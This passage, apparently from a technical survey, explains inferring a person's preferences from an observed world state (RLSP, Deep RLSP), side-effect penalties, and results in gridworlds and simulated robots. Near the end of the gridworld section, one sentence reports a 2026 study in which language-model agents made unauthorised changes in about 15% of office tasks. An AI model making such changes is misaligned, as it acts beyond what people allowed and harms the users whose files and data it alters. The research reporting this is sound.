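The two slopes balance near θ = −0.40. At that weight Alice would still break the vase 40% of the time, a mild preference that seems about right after one observation of one choice. The evidence makes the weight negative, but how negative depends largely on the prior. With a prior whose standard deviation was 3, the same evidence would give −1.56.

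More steps strengthen the evidence that Alice cares about the vase, but the estimate of her preference levels off. Suppose Alice faces the same choice at each of 20 steps, always has two actions, and can't mend the vase if she breaks it. With the standard prior, the estimate is about −1.17. With 40 steps it is still −1.17 to two decimal places, although the evidence against indifference is about a million times stronger. The estimate levels off because the modelled Alice looks ahead. If she breaks the vase early, it stays broken for all the remaining steps, so even a moderate dislike of broken vases is enough to keep her careful. A single best estimate gives the probable strength of her preference, but not how sure the robot should be that she has one.

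### Sampling rewards instead

Shah and colleagues also wrote a version of the algorithm that tracks this uncertainty. It draws many sets of weights from the posterior using *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), a standard family of methods for sampling from a distribution that is hard to compute directly.

The sampler begins with a θ drawn from the prior. It proposes a random θ nearby, solves the soft Bellman equations for it, and multiplies the likelihood of s_0 by the prior to get a score. If the new score is higher, the sampler moves to the new θ. If it is lower, the sampler moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new score to the old one, and otherwise stays put. It then records its current θ and proposes again. Over a long run, it visits each region of weights in proportion to the region's posterior probability.

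In the one-step case, a sampler at θ = 0 would always accept a move to −0.4. It would accept a move to −1 with probability 0.89 and a move to +1 with probability 0.33.

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir had proposed a similar scheme for recorded behaviour. As they note, the sampler needs only ratios of scores, so it never has to compute the constant that makes the posterior add up to 1.

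After one step, the full posterior still leaves much uncertainty about θ. Its mean is −0.41, almost the same as the best estimate, but there is about a one in three chance that θ is positive and Alice likes broken vases. There is also a 26% chance that θ is below −1, in which case a broken vase would bother her far more than the estimate suggests. After 20 steps, the chance that θ is positive is below one in 100,000.

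Whether this extra information is useful depends on what the robot does with it. If the robot only has to maximize its average reward, it needs only the mean. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy for the mean reward is also the best on average over the posterior. They also argue that posteriors over rewards typically have several peaks, which can make the mean a better summary than the single most probable reward.

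The rest of the posterior is more useful to a robot that wants to avoid bad outcomes or can ask questions. Suppose the robot could gain 0.5 by going through the vase and leaving it broken for one step. If it went by the mean, it would do so, because the expected loss to Alice is only 0.41. A cautious robot would walk round the vase, because there is a 26% chance that the loss is more than 1. Shah and colleagues suggest using the posterior for such risk-averse policies. They also suggest that the robot could ask Alice about the features it is unsure about, or those where it is sure but its estimate conflicts with the specified reward.

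They did not pursue any of this. In their first experiments, the sampler was slower and noisier than the gradient method, and they reduced its samples to the mean anyway, which discards most of the benefit of sampling. The gradient method was the sensible choice for a demonstration in small gridworlds, but the published RLSP results therefore come from a robot that has a single best guess about Alice and no measure of its uncertainty.

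Researchers have since made Bayesian inference of rewards faster, though for recorded demonstrations rather than a single state. Inference is slow mainly because the sampler normally has to solve a planning problem before it can score each new reward. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a sampler that avoids this by working mainly with Q-values, from which a reward is easy to compute. *Variational inference* fits a simple distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it. This is faster, but *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that an earlier variational method gave unreliable uncertainty estimates when the learner had to choose which demonstrations to request.

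*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weakness to that method's use of a single best guess for the Q-values, which makes the posterior too narrow. Its method keeps a distribution over Q-values and is the first Bayesian method of this kind to learn from raw pixels.

A single-state sampler could also avoid planning by working with Q-values, since Alice's policy follows directly from them. It would still have to sum over her possible histories to score each proposal. Demonstrations make that sum unnecessary, because the observer has already seen what the person did.

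## What the exact method inferred in small test worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five gridworlds, which are small maps where an agent moves one square at a time. They designed each world to show a particular property of the method, and RLSP fails in one of them.

### A job with something missing

Giving the robot the reward inferred from s_0 would be a poor test of RLSP, because the robot would usually do nothing. RLSP assumes that Alice reached s_0 by pursuing her reward, so the reward it infers will very likely rate s_0 as highly as any other state. The robot starts in s_0, so if it can stay there, it has no reason to move. An observer then couldn't tell whether it had learned to protect the vase or had learned nothing.

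Shah and colleagues therefore gave the robot a job as well. Each world comes with a true reward, a specified reward that usually leaves out part of the true one, a start state and an observed state. In the vase room, the specified reward is 1 for each step the robot spends at the purple door, and the true reward also subtracts 1 for each step with a broken vase. RLSP infers Alice's weights, θ_Alice, and the robot plans with a weighted sum:

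θ_final = θ_Alice + λ · θ_spec

The robot's score is its expected true reward as a fraction of the best possible policy's. Lindner and Shah, who reused these worlds in 2021, explain that the specified rewards are designed to encourage bad behaviour. If the robot breaks the vase under its specified reward but goes round it under the sum, the difference must come from θ_Alice.

λ sets how much the robot's job counts. Suppose RLSP has inferred a weight of −0.5 for each step a vase is broken, and going round the vase gets the robot to the door two steps later. If breaking the vase would leave it broken for 18 steps, the robot loses 9 points by breaking it and 2λ by going round, so it takes the detour only if λ is below 4.5. If λ is too low, though, the robot may neglect its job and carry on with whatever RLSP inferred Alice was doing.

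Shah and colleagues tuned this trade-off for both RLSP and the rival methods, which keeps the comparison fair. But a household robot has no true reward to tune against, and Lindner and Shah concede that there is no clear way to set λ. Adding the two rewards is only one way to combine them, though it is good enough for a test.

### The rival methods

The simplest rival was a robot that takes its specified reward at face value. Another robot also paid a penalty for any departure from the features it first observed:

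r(s) = θ_spec · f(s) − λ · ‖f(s) − f(s_0)‖

The double bars stand for the distance between the two lists of features. This penalty applies to every change in a feature, including changes the robot didn't cause and changes someone wanted.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a more careful penalty. *Relative reachability* measures how many states the robot has put out of reach, compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing:

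d(s; b) = (1/N) · Σ max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0), summing over all states x

Here s is the current state, N is the number of states, and b is the *baseline*, the state the world would be in by now if the robot had stood still. In the version Shah and colleagues used, reach(s, x) is the highest probability with which the robot could get from s to x, given unlimited time. Taking the maximum with zero means that only lost possibilities count.

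Once the robot breaks the only vase in a room, it can never return to a state in which the vase is intact. Such states make up about half of all states, so the robot receives a penalty of about 0.5 on every step from then on. It receives no penalty for moving a chair that it could move back.

Krakovna and colleagues wanted a penalty that grows with the damage, because an earlier measure gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred. Each broken vase halves the number of states still within reach, so their penalty is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten. It soon levels off, and the tenth vase adds only about 0.001.

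The penalty doesn't depend on what people want. Krakovna and colleagues raise this problem with the example of a robot that has to break eggs to make an omelette. They answer that the designer can weigh the penalty against the task reward, so that a large reward for the omelette outweighs the broken eggs but the small gain from a shortcut doesn't outweigh a broken vase. This works as long as the specified reward includes the omelette. If people want an irreversible change that the designer forgot to include, nothing offsets the penalty, and the robot will avoid making it.

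Relative reachability was still a serious alternative to RLSP. The version in the comparison was among the best performers in Krakovna and colleagues' own gridworlds. Like RLSP, it requires known dynamics, but it doesn't need a hand-written list of features.

### What RLSP inferred in each world

In the main comparison, RLSP knew Alice's start state. The table shows whether each robot did what the true reward required.

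| World | Specified reward alone | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Toy train | no | no | yes | yes |
| Apple collection | no | no | no | yes |
| Batteries, easy | yes | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | yes |
| Batteries, hard | no | no | no | yes |
| Far-away vase | no | yes | yes | no |

In the vase room, RLSP gave broken vases a negative weight, and the robot went around the vase on its way to the purple door. The penalties worked just as well, because breaking the vase would have changed the count of broken vases and put every state with an intact vase out of reach.

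RLSP also gave carpet a small positive weight, although this room gives very little evidence about whether Alice likes carpet. Paths to the top door usually cross carpet, so the histories that fit s_0 contained more steps on carpet than the model would otherwise have predicted. RLSP attributed part of the excess to a preference for carpet. The mistake did no harm here because nobody minds where the robot walks.

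The toy train world adds a train that runs along a fixed track and breaks if anyone steps on it. The true reward penalizes broken trains and broken vases. Each position of the train also has its own feature, so a method could mistakenly give weight to where the train is. RLSP gave negative weights to broken vases and broken trains. It gave no weight to any position of the train, because a preference about where the train should be would not have helped to explain s_0. The robot walked over a carpet and avoided both the vase and the train.

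The robot with the deviation penalty broke the train immediately. A moving train keeps deviating from the observed features because it leaves its old position and occupies a new one. Breaking the train keeps it in place but changes one other feature. Relative reachability avoided this mistake because the train would have moved even if the robot had done nothing, whereas breaking it was irreversible.

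Krakovna and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in a sushi restaurant, where a robot that used the starting state as its baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it. They expected RLSP to interfere in changing environments too, because it uses the same baseline. The toy train is some evidence against this. RLSP doesn't penalise departures from s_0 as such, and it learns nothing about Alice from features that change whatever she does. But the test only partly answers the objection, because the train keeps returning to where it started, unlike a dish that has been eaten.

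The apple world has three apple trees and a basket, which was empty in s_-T and holds two apples in s_0. The specified reward is zero everywhere, and the true reward is 1 for each apple in the basket. RLSP inferred a positive weight on apples in the basket, a negative weight on apples still on the trees and a small positive weight on carrying an apple. The last two are spurious, but any robot with these weights will pick apples and put them in the basket, as the robot did in this test.

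None of the rival methods could have passed the apple test. When the specified reward is zero, every policy is equally good, so the robot that relied on it acted arbitrarily. A penalty can only subtract reward, so a robot with only a penalty does best by leaving everything alone. The apple world therefore shows that s_0 can reveal a task, but it doesn't show that inferring rewards from s_0 avoids side effects better than a penalty does.

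The battery world allows a better comparison, because the other methods have a specified reward to work with. It has no vases or carpets, and the train is unbreakable but stops after ten steps without a new battery. There were two batteries in s_-T and one in s_0, and nobody replaces them. The true reward is for the train running and for the robot being at the purple door. The specified reward is the same as the true one in the easy version but includes only the door in the hard version.

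A robot that follows its specified reward passes the easy version and lets the train stop in the hard one. Both penalties count using a battery as a side effect. In the easy version, the reward for a running train can outweigh a small penalty. In the hard version, the designer wants the train to run but left it out of the reward, so even a small penalty stops the robot from using the battery.

RLSP inferred from the missing battery and the running train that Alice wanted the train to run and also that she didn't want batteries, since the two preferences predict nearly the same behaviour. In both versions the robot picked up the remaining battery and waited at the purple door, leaving only to deliver the battery to the train. The inferred dislike of batteries caused no problems because the robot could do little else with one. In a house with many spare batteries, the same negative weight could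 lead a robot to throw them away.

### The vase that nobody walked past

In the last world, the vase is far from Alice's shortest route to her goal but stands on the robot's route. RLSP inferred a weight close to zero on broken vases, and the robot walked straight through the vase. Shah and Krasheninnikov explain that Alice could have broken this vase only by taking a very long detour. Such histories add little to the likelihood, so the intact vase is almost no evidence of whether she minds breaking vases.

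Shah and colleagues present this as a limitation of their algorithm, whereas Lindner and Shah say that an algorithm *should not* learn anything significant about vases from such a room. Both descriptions are fair, because the inference is correct but the robot still breaks the vase.

The robot makes this mistake because it acts on a single best guess, and a guess of zero can mean either that Alice doesn't care about vases or that the robot has no evidence about whether she does. With a standard Gaussian prior and no evidence, there is still a 16% chance that her weight is below −1, which the sampling version of the algorithm could have shown. The penalties protect the vase here because they don't require evidence about Alice.

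### When the robot doesn't know where Alice began

A robot will rarely know the start state. Shah and colleagues therefore ran RLSP again, treating every state as equally likely to be the start state.

Most of the weights shrank because the method now summed over more possible histories. In the room and train worlds, many of the newly possible journeys never took Alice near the vase, so the intact vase was weaker evidence that she cared about it. In the apple world, the weight on apples in the basket fell because the basket might not have started empty. A few weights grew. The weight on broken trains became slightly more negative, and Shah and colleagues think this may be because some of the new start states put Alice closer to the train, where she had more chances to break it.

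Making the start state less certain also corrected an error by reducing the small preference for carpet that RLSP had inferred in the vase room to almost nothing. When RLSP was given Alice's exact starting position, it had only a few possible journeys to consider, and nearly all of them crossed carpet. The less certain start state allowed more journeys, many of which did not cross carpet.

In the battery world, the change led RLSP to infer a tiny positive weight on the train losing charge. Because of how this world works, the battery must have gone into the train two steps before the observation. If the train began with very little charge, Alice must therefore have let it stop when she could have prevented this. The robot still delivered the battery in both versions, and it still harvested apples in the apple world.

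Surprisingly, the robot now avoided the far-away vase. If Alice had started at the purple door, her shortest route to the black door would have gone through the vase. She therefore had a real chance of breaking it in some of the histories under consideration, so its survival became evidence again. Shah and colleagues describe the earlier failure as a kind of overfitting to the few journeys consistent with a known start.

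This result is easy to overstate. If Alice did start in the bottom left corner, the robot spared the vase because it considered journeys she never made. The evidence is also likely to be weak. Suppose an indifferent Alice would have gone through the vase from one in ten of the possible start states. An intact vase is then only about 1.1 times as likely if she cares about it as if she doesn't (1 to 0.9). But the robot acts on its best guess however unsure it should be, and even a slightly negative weight can make a short detour worthwhile.

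In a real house, though, Alice would have walked between many different places over the years. A robot that assumes a uniform distribution over her starting points may therefore be closer to the truth than one that accounts only for a single trip from the corner.

### When the robot gets the horizon wrong

The robot also has to assume how long Alice had been acting. To test the effect of this assumption, Shah and colleagues varied the horizon that RLSP assumed and kept the robot's working time fixed. They used the uniform distribution over start states because a known start state is often inconsistent with a wrong horizon. For example, if Alice needed six steps to cross the room, she could not have crossed it within a three-step horizon.

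The robot did worse when RLSP assumed too short a horizon. One or two actions could have served many different goals, so even a robot that had seen them would have learned little about what Alice wanted. The robot therefore had little to add to its specified reward.

When the assumed horizon was too long, RLSP still correctly inferred what the robot should not do, but it got worse at inferring tasks. In the apple world, picking only two apples in an assumed 100 steps suggested that Alice had little interest in apples, so the robot no longer had a reason to pick more.

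The method did poorly in the battery world for a different reason. If Alice had been there for 100 steps, she must have waited until the 98th to put the battery in. A battery runs the train for only ten steps, so the train must have stood idle for most of that time. Hardly any reward explains this behaviour, because Alice would have acted sooner if she wanted the train to run and would have had no reason to act otherwise.

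Shah and colleagues say it is important to choose an appropriate horizon, but report that performance "degrades gracefully" when the horizon is wrong. They found that, at worst, the robot did about as well as with its specified reward alone. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, describe RLSP as highly sensitive to the horizon. Their own method considers pasts of every length, so it doesn't need one.

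These judgements differ less than they seem to, because they concern different uses. Shah and colleagues scored the robot's behaviour, which also depended on a specified reward. In the vase room, that reward will still get the robot to the purple door even if it has learned nothing about Alice. Chandra and colleagues wanted to infer an agent's goal for its own sake, so no specified reward could make up for a wrong inference. Even for a robot, the specified reward may not help much. In the apple world it is zero, so a robot relying on it alone would pick apples only by chance.

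Shah and colleagues add that the robustness they found to the horizon and the start state may be specific to their gridworlds. Real people make long plans with many stages, and a robot that assumes too short a horizon will see only part of a plan. If Alice has pushed all her living room furniture into the middle of the room because she is about to paint, a robot that considers only her last hour might conclude that she likes it there.

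### How much five gridworlds can show

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a widely known set of gridworlds, argues that such worlds are useful for research because their simplicity keeps confounding factors out of an experiment. It also treats them as a minimal check, since an algorithm that behaves unsafely in a simple world is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one. The deviation penalty fails this check, because the agent using it smashed a toy train to keep it from moving.

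Passing the check is much weaker evidence. RLSP received the correct dynamics and a short list of features that included everything the true reward depended on. Shah and colleagues also chose the start state and the observed state of each world. The tests therefore show that RLSP can recover a preference from a state designed to reveal it, but not how often the rooms people live in reveal their preferences.

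These experiments showed that a single state, with no record of anyone's actions, can contain enough information for a robot to infer both that it should spare a vase and that it should pick apples, which one could reasonably have doubted beforehand. The hard battery world is the most persuasive case, because the robot had to use up a resource irreversibly and without instructions, and could infer from s_0 that it should. The result doesn't depend on computing the sums exactly, since Deep RLSP later produced the same behaviour in all five worlds with the same hand-written features.

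The experiments do not show how the method scales. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that exact relative reachability is not feasible beyond gridworlds, because it has to compare every pair of states. Exact RLSP is also infeasible beyond gridworlds. Researchers now look for side effects in much larger settings. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier language models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of those where the model achieved its goal. An office with files, calendars and messages has far too many possible states for either exact method to list.

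## Simulating the past backwards with learned models

Exact RLSP is infeasible even for a simple robot, because the angle and speed of a joint can take any value in a range, which gives the robot infinitely many states. Rounding the values helps very little, since a state made up of 15 numbers with ten possible values each would still leave 10¹⁵ states to list. Simulating many histories forwards and keeping those that end in s_0 doesn't work either, because a simulation would almost never reproduce the exact angle and speed of every joint.

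Deep RLSP, which Lindner and Shah published with Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan in 2021, simulates backwards from the observed state, s_0, so every history it produces ends there. A sample of a few hundred histories can then approximate the full sum.

### Two models that run in reverse

An ordinary simulation alternates between a policy, which picks an action, and the dynamics, which give the next state. A backward simulation needs a counterpart to each:

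- The *inverse policy*, π⁻¹(a_t | s_t+1), gives the probability of each action Alice might have taken just before she arrived in s_t+1.
- The *inverse environment dynamics*, P⁻¹(s_t | s_t+1, a_t), give the probability of each state she might have been in when she took that action.

(The similar term "inverse dynamics" usually means a model that takes two successive states and returns the action between them.)

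In a Markov decision process, the probability of a whole past is the product of these factors:

p(past | s_0, θ) = ∏ π⁻¹(a_t | s_t+1, θ) · P⁻¹(s_t | s_t+1, a_t, θ), over t from −1 back to −T

Suppose the observed state is a Cheetah balancing on its front leg. The inverse policy predicts the last torques the Cheetah applied to its joints, and the inverse environment dynamics model predicts the slightly earlier posture from which those torques would have led to the balance. Repeating this step gives a plausible account of how the Cheetah launched itself into that position.

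The dynamics of a room are the same whoever is in it, but the inverse dynamics are not. By Bayes' rule, as *From Past to Future* sets it out in a 2023 analysis of reversed transitions, the probability of an earlier state depends on how often the agent visits that state and how it acts there:

P⁻¹(s | s', a) ∝ P(s' | s, a) · π(a | s) · d(s)

Here d(s) is how often the agent is in s. Suppose Alice is against the right-hand wall and her last action was a step to the right. She either came from the neighbouring square or was already at the wall and bumped into it. These two pasts are equally likely if she wanders at random and visits both squares equally often, but the bump is much less likely if she is on her way to a door. Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2023) likewise note in *Backward Learning for Goal-Conditioned Policies* that a deterministic maze becomes non-deterministic when a model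 unrolls it backwards.

Strictly, then, both inverse models depend on what Alice wants, so the robot should relearn both whenever its guess at θ changes. Lindner and Shah relearn only the inverse policy and train the inverse environment dynamics once, mostly on random movement. This is a reasonable shortcut for their simulated robots, whose physics they describe as almost deterministic in both directions. In a room full of walls, it could lead the robot to infer a past in which Alice wandered at random.

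### Backward counts minus forward counts

The exact gradient compares the features along a trajectory with the features that the current θ predicts from the same start. Deep RLSP estimates both from samples and leaves out the correction for chance:

∇ ln p(s_0 | θ) ≈ average of [ Σ f(s_t) going backwards from s_0 − Σ f(s_t) going forwards from s_-T ]

The robot simulates T steps backwards from s_0 and adds up the features along the way. It then runs the current policy forwards for T steps from the state it reached, s_-T, and adds up the features again. The gradient is the backward total minus the forward total, so features gain weight if they are more common in the backward trajectories and lose weight if they are more common in the forward ones.

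The two totals can differ because only the backward trajectories have to include s_0.

Lindner and Shah illustrate this with the unbroken vase. Suppose the horizon is three steps and the robot gives broken vases a weight of +1, as if Alice wanted them broken. The vase is whole in s_0 and nothing mends a broken vase, so it is whole throughout every backward trajectory, and the backward count of broken vases is 0. In a forward trajectory, an Alice with this reward heads for the vase. If she breaks it on her first step, it is broken in three of the four states, so the forward count is 3. The gradient is 0 − 3 = −3. With Lindner and Shah's learning rate of 0.01 for simulated robots, the weight would fall from 1 to 0.97.

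The robot then repeats the comparison with the new weight, and the gradient shrinks as the forward Alice breaks the vase less often.

All of this relies on an inverse model that has learned that broken vases don't mend. If the model simulated a past in which a broken vase became whole, the robot would add that broken vase to the backward count and treat it as something Alice had chosen.

### The training loop

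Computing the gradient requires features, a policy, the forward dynamics and the two inverse models. Lindner and Shah take the forward dynamics from a simulator and train neural networks for the rest. The robot can collect the initial data without human input by moving at random.

The features come from a *variational autoencoder*, a network that learns to encode each state as a list of numbers and then reconstruct the state from the list. The list of 30 numbers is used as f(s), and the reward is kept linear in them to guard against a reward that just picks out s_0. Unlike "broken vases", these features have no names, so nobody can tell from the weights what the robot has inferred about Alice's wishes.

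Lindner and Shah trained the autoencoder on 100 random runs and the inverse environment dynamics on 1,000. For one task, keeping a pendulum upright, they added runs from an expert policy, because under random actions the pendulum falls so quickly that the inverse model never learns what a balanced one looks like. This makes the pendulum a weaker test, since the training data already contained unlabelled examples of the desired behaviour.

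After this preparation, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It trains a policy for the current θ with *soft actor-critic* (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that favours randomness as well as reward and so fits the Boltzmann-rational model of Alice. Each round gives the Cheetah 10,000 steps of practice, normally starting from the previous round's policy.
2. It trains the inverse policy by letting the current policy act in stored states and learning to predict the action from the state that follows. The network outputs a mixture of five bell curves, because quite different actions can lead to the same place.
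3. It simulates 200 trajectories backwards and 200 forwards, subtracts the feature totals and updates θ.
4. It stores these trajectories as training data for later rounds, after correcting them.

The correction in the last step, which Lindner and Shah call relabelling, keeps mistakes from accumulating. A backward trajectory may contain a transition that the physics doesn't allow, so the algorithm puts the simulator in the earlier state, executes the proposed action and stores the state that actually follows. Later training uses these corrected transitions, but the gradient has already been computed from the uncorrected trajectory.

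The horizon starts at one step. It grows by one step when the gradient becomes small or after ten updates, whichever comes first, and stops growing at ten steps, so a full run makes only about 100 updates to θ. Lindner and Shah found this gradual growth crucial, because it is much easier to make short backward and forward trajectories agree. If the robot observes several states, it averages their gradients.

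### What the robot loses without a start state

Suppose someone sees Alice leaving San Francisco airport. She must have taken a different flight if she started in New York than if she started in Tokyo. Lindner and Shah use this example to show that the right backward model depends on where Alice began. To build that knowledge into the inverse models, they would have to train them only on trajectories that start where Alice might have started and last exactly T steps. They trained on a wider mix of trajectories instead, which discards that information.

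In return, the models are trained on the kinds of states they will be used on, and the method works when the start state is unknown. The exact choice of horizon also matters less. With too long a horizon, exact RLSP wrongly treated two apples in 100 steps as evidence that Alice didn't care for apples. Deep RLSP can't draw that conclusion, even when it would be correct, because it has no information that the basket was empty 100 steps earlier.

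Lindner and Shah tested a version that gives a backward trajectory more weight when its earliest state resembles a known start state, to guard against the degenerate history in which Alice did nothing. The gridworld results didn't change, and the simulated robots showed no consistent improvement. These results provide little evidence about how well the precaution works, because the do-nothing history had not appeared without it.

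### The gridworlds again

Lindner and Shah first reran the five gridworlds, and Deep RLSP behaved as exact RLSP had. They kept the original hand-written features because an autoencoder could not have found them. The purple door, for example, is a location that nothing distinguishes from other locations.

They also tested a much simpler method, AverageFeatures, which ignores history. It assumes that s_0 is probably a good state, since Alice's actions led to it, and uses the features of s_0 as the weights:

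θ = f(s_0) / ‖f(s_0)‖

In the vase room, s_0 has no broken vases, so this method gives broken vases a weight of zero and the robot breaks the vase. Lindner and Shah concede that this is a quirk of the encoding and that a feature counting unbroken vases would probably have fixed it.

AverageFeatures fails more fundamentally in the battery world. Because one battery is left in s_0, it gives batteries a positive weight, which rewards the robot for not using them up. Inferring that Alice spent a battery on purpose requires a method that accounts for how the train kept running. In the apple world, the robot puts apples in the basket with AverageFeatures, but it is also rewarded for staying where it started, so it avoids the farthest tree.

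### Running, hopping and balancing a pole

The main tests used the MuJoCo physics simulator. Besides the pendulum and the Cheetah, they included the Hopper, a one-legged robot. For each task, Lindner and Shah used SAC to train an expert on the true reward and took 1, 10 or 50 states from its runs. Deep RLSP inferred a reward from these states. Lindner and Shah then used SAC to train a new policy on the inferred reward and scored that policy with the true reward.

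The comparison included two more methods, Waypoints and GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning). Waypoints, which also ignores history, rewards the robot for resembling any one of the observed states instead of their average. GAIL trains a policy until a second network has trouble telling the policy's behaviour from the expert's. GAIL had more information than the other methods because it also received the expert's action and the next state for every state.

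The table shows the average score over three runs, with the standard error in brackets. The expert's score is next to each task. With one state, Waypoints is the same as AverageFeatures.

| Task (expert's score) | States | Deep RLSP | GAIL | AverageFeatures | Waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (1,000) | 1 | 303 (299) | 1,000 (0) | 6 (2) | n/a |
| | 10 | 335 (333) | 1,000 (0) | 3 (1) | 4 (1) |
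| | 50 | 339 (331) | 1,000 (0) | 6 (4) | 3.7 (0.3) |
| Cheetah, forward (13,236) | 1 | 4,591 (2,073) | −288 (55) | 6,466 (3,343) | n/a |
| | 10 | 6,917 (421) | −296 (172) | 6,245 (2,352) | −10 (23) |
| | 50 | 6,078 (589) | −54 (295) | 4,504 (2,970) | −126 (38) |
| Cheetah, backward (13,361) | 1 | 5,730 (2,733) | −335 (46) | 12,443 (645) | n/a |
| | 10 | 7,917 (249) | −283 (45) | 12,829 (651) | −80 (388) |
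| | 50 | 7,588 (171) | 2,113 (1,015) | 11,616 (178) | −509 (87) |
| Hopper, fall ends the run (3,274) | 1 | 68 (8) | 991 (9) | 99 (45) | n/a |
| | 10 | 47 (21) | 813 (200) | 159 (126) | 58 (7) |
| | 50 | 72 (1) | 501 (227) | 65 (36) | 14 (4) |
| Hopper, fall costs points (3,363) | 1 | 1,850 (634) | 990 (9) | 2,537 (363) | n/a |
| | 10 | 2,998 (62) | 784 (229) | 3,103 (64) | 709 (133) |
| | 50 | 1,667 (737) | 508 (259) | 2,078 (581) | 1,612 (785) |

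Deep RLSP learned to make the Cheetah run in both directions, scoring roughly a third to three-fifths as high as the expert. Giving it more states didn't reliably help, and it often did worse with 50 than with 10. With only three runs per entry, many of these differences could be due to chance.

No pendulum run can score above 1,000, so Deep RLSP's average of 303 with a standard error of 299 almost certainly means that one run kept the pole up for about 900 steps and the other two dropped it at once. The same pattern fits the rows for 10 and 50 states, so Deep RLSP seems to have solved this easy task about one time in three, while GAIL solved it every time.

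The Hopper has two sets of scores because the first set puzzled Lindner and Shah. The Deep RLSP policies looked acceptable on video but scored close to zero. The robot was hopping but often fell, which ended the run, whereas the GAIL policies stood still or toppled slowly and so collected more points. Lindner and Shah then scored the same policies in a version where the robot loses points for falling but the run continues. Changing the measure after seeing the results is a little uncomfortable, but they report both versions. The second measures hopping better, and it favours AverageFeatures as much as Deep RLSP.

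The AverageFeatures results are the most awkward in the table for Deep RLSP, which trains several networks to reconstruct how the robot reached s_0. AverageFeatures uses no information about that history, yet it has the higher average in nine of the twelve Cheetah and Hopper rows. Most of those leads are within the noise, but the lead on running backwards is large. AverageFeatures gets 87 to 96% of the expert's score there, while Deep RLSP gets 43 to 59%.

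Lindner and Shah conclude that a single state specifies running very well. A MuJoCo state contains the speed of each joint as well as its position, which helps because it reveals much more than a photograph would. The linear form of the AverageFeatures reward probably helps too, since the reward keeps growing in the direction of its features instead of peaking at s_0. If some of those features track speed, the robot gets more reward by going faster, which is right for a runner. AverageFeatures failed completely at balancing a pole, which needs to stay where it is.

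The running scores are therefore good evidence that a single state can reveal a goal, but they don't support the idea that simulating the past is what reveals it. Evidence for that idea has to come from other tests, such as the battery world.

### Two skills without a reward

A method like Deep RLSP would be most useful for behaviour that is hard to capture in a reward function. Lindner and Shah trained the Cheetah with DADS, an algorithm that discovers varied skills without any reward, and kept the only two skills that weren't forms of running. In one, the Cheetah moves forward in big leaps, and in the other, it balances on its front leg and edges forward.

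Deep RLSP learned a recognisable version of the balancing skill from a single state. The Cheetah stands on one leg and moves slowly forward in small jumps, though more erratically than the original. It sometimes drops back to its feet or falls on its back. Lindner and Shah add that its head sometimes touches the ground. With one transition, GAIL learned to balance the Cheetah on its front leg and head, but without moving forward much. With 10 or 50 transitions, the GAIL policies didn't look like balancing at all.

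Jumping was harder to learn than balancing. Deep RLSP produced erratic hops from one state, slightly bigger jumps from 10 and a fairly close match to the original jumping from 50. Lindner and Shah suspect that a jumping state is less informative. The low joint speeds in the balancing state show that the Cheetah isn't in the middle of a flip, so holding that pose was probably the goal. A Cheetah in mid-air at high speed could be doing many things. With GAIL, the Cheetah barely left the ground when trained on 1 or 10 transitions but hopped forward smoothly when trained on 50.

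AverageFeatures and Waypoints produced nothing that resembled either skill. This is the best evidence from the simulated robots that simulating the past adds something, but it covers only two skills of one robot, and the researchers judged the resemblance themselves by watching videos. They also tried to measure it by training a small network to tell the original behaviour from the copy, expecting better copies to be harder to distinguish. The scores barely differed between methods, even though some copies were obviously bad, so the researchers discarded the test.

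The videos show the policies that Deep RLSP trained while inferring the rewards. When Lindner and Shah optimised the inferred rewards for longer, as they had done for running, the jumping Cheetah became very erratic and the balancing one tended to fall over or do forward flips. So the inferred reward was good enough to guide a lightly trained policy but did not accurately describe the skill. Training the policy more in every round reduced the problem in early trials, but they lacked the resources to run this in full.

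### Ten steps into the past

The inverse models were the weakest part of the system. Lindner and Shah report that good ones were quite hard to train, and that this could be a significant barrier to practical use. Each backward step starts from the previous prediction, so errors compound. The simulated pasts looked reasonable for up to 10 steps but became much less accurate between 10 and 30. Horizons of up to 30 steps also gave worse results.

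Ten steps is a very short history when the pendulum has to stay up for 1,000 steps to earn a full score, and building a house of cards would take far more than ten small movements. Lindner and Shah attribute the unsteady balancing to the short horizon, since a policy can match the expert over ten steps and still let the pendulum fall later. So although Deep RLSP no longer needs the correct horizon, it can use only evidence that a very short history can explain.

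Lindner and Shah also tried replacing the simulator with a learned model of the forward dynamics. The resulting rewards and policies worked in the learned model but not in the actual environment. Updating the features and the inverse dynamics during the run didn't help, and sometimes made the results much worse. The algorithm also needed a lot of computation, because it trains several networks, uses them to simulate possible demonstrations and then has to imitate those demonstrations. They thought the approach was unlikely to work for much bigger environments or real robots without better models, but expected progress elsewhere in machine learning to provide them.

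### Backward models before and since

Researchers had used models that run backwards before 2021. *Recall Traces* (2018) used one to find routes into states already known to have high reward, which helped an agent learn faster. *Generative predecessor models for sample-efficient imitation learning* (2019) trained a model to propose states and actions likely to lead eventually to a state an expert had demonstrated, so that an agent could learn to recover from its mistakes. Both started from states already known to be worth reaching, whereas Deep RLSP uses the backward model to find out why someone might have wanted to reach a state.

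Most later work has kept to the older use. Höftmann and colleagues trained a backward model on images of a maze, simulated paths back from a chosen goal and joined them into a map. An agent that learned from the shortest paths reached a single goal from 88 to 93% of the positions, some of them 37 steps away. Joining simulated paths is one way to cover a longer distance than a single simulation could. *Looking Backward* (2024) objects that the method depends heavily on the quality of its backward model and was tested only in fairly simple mazes.

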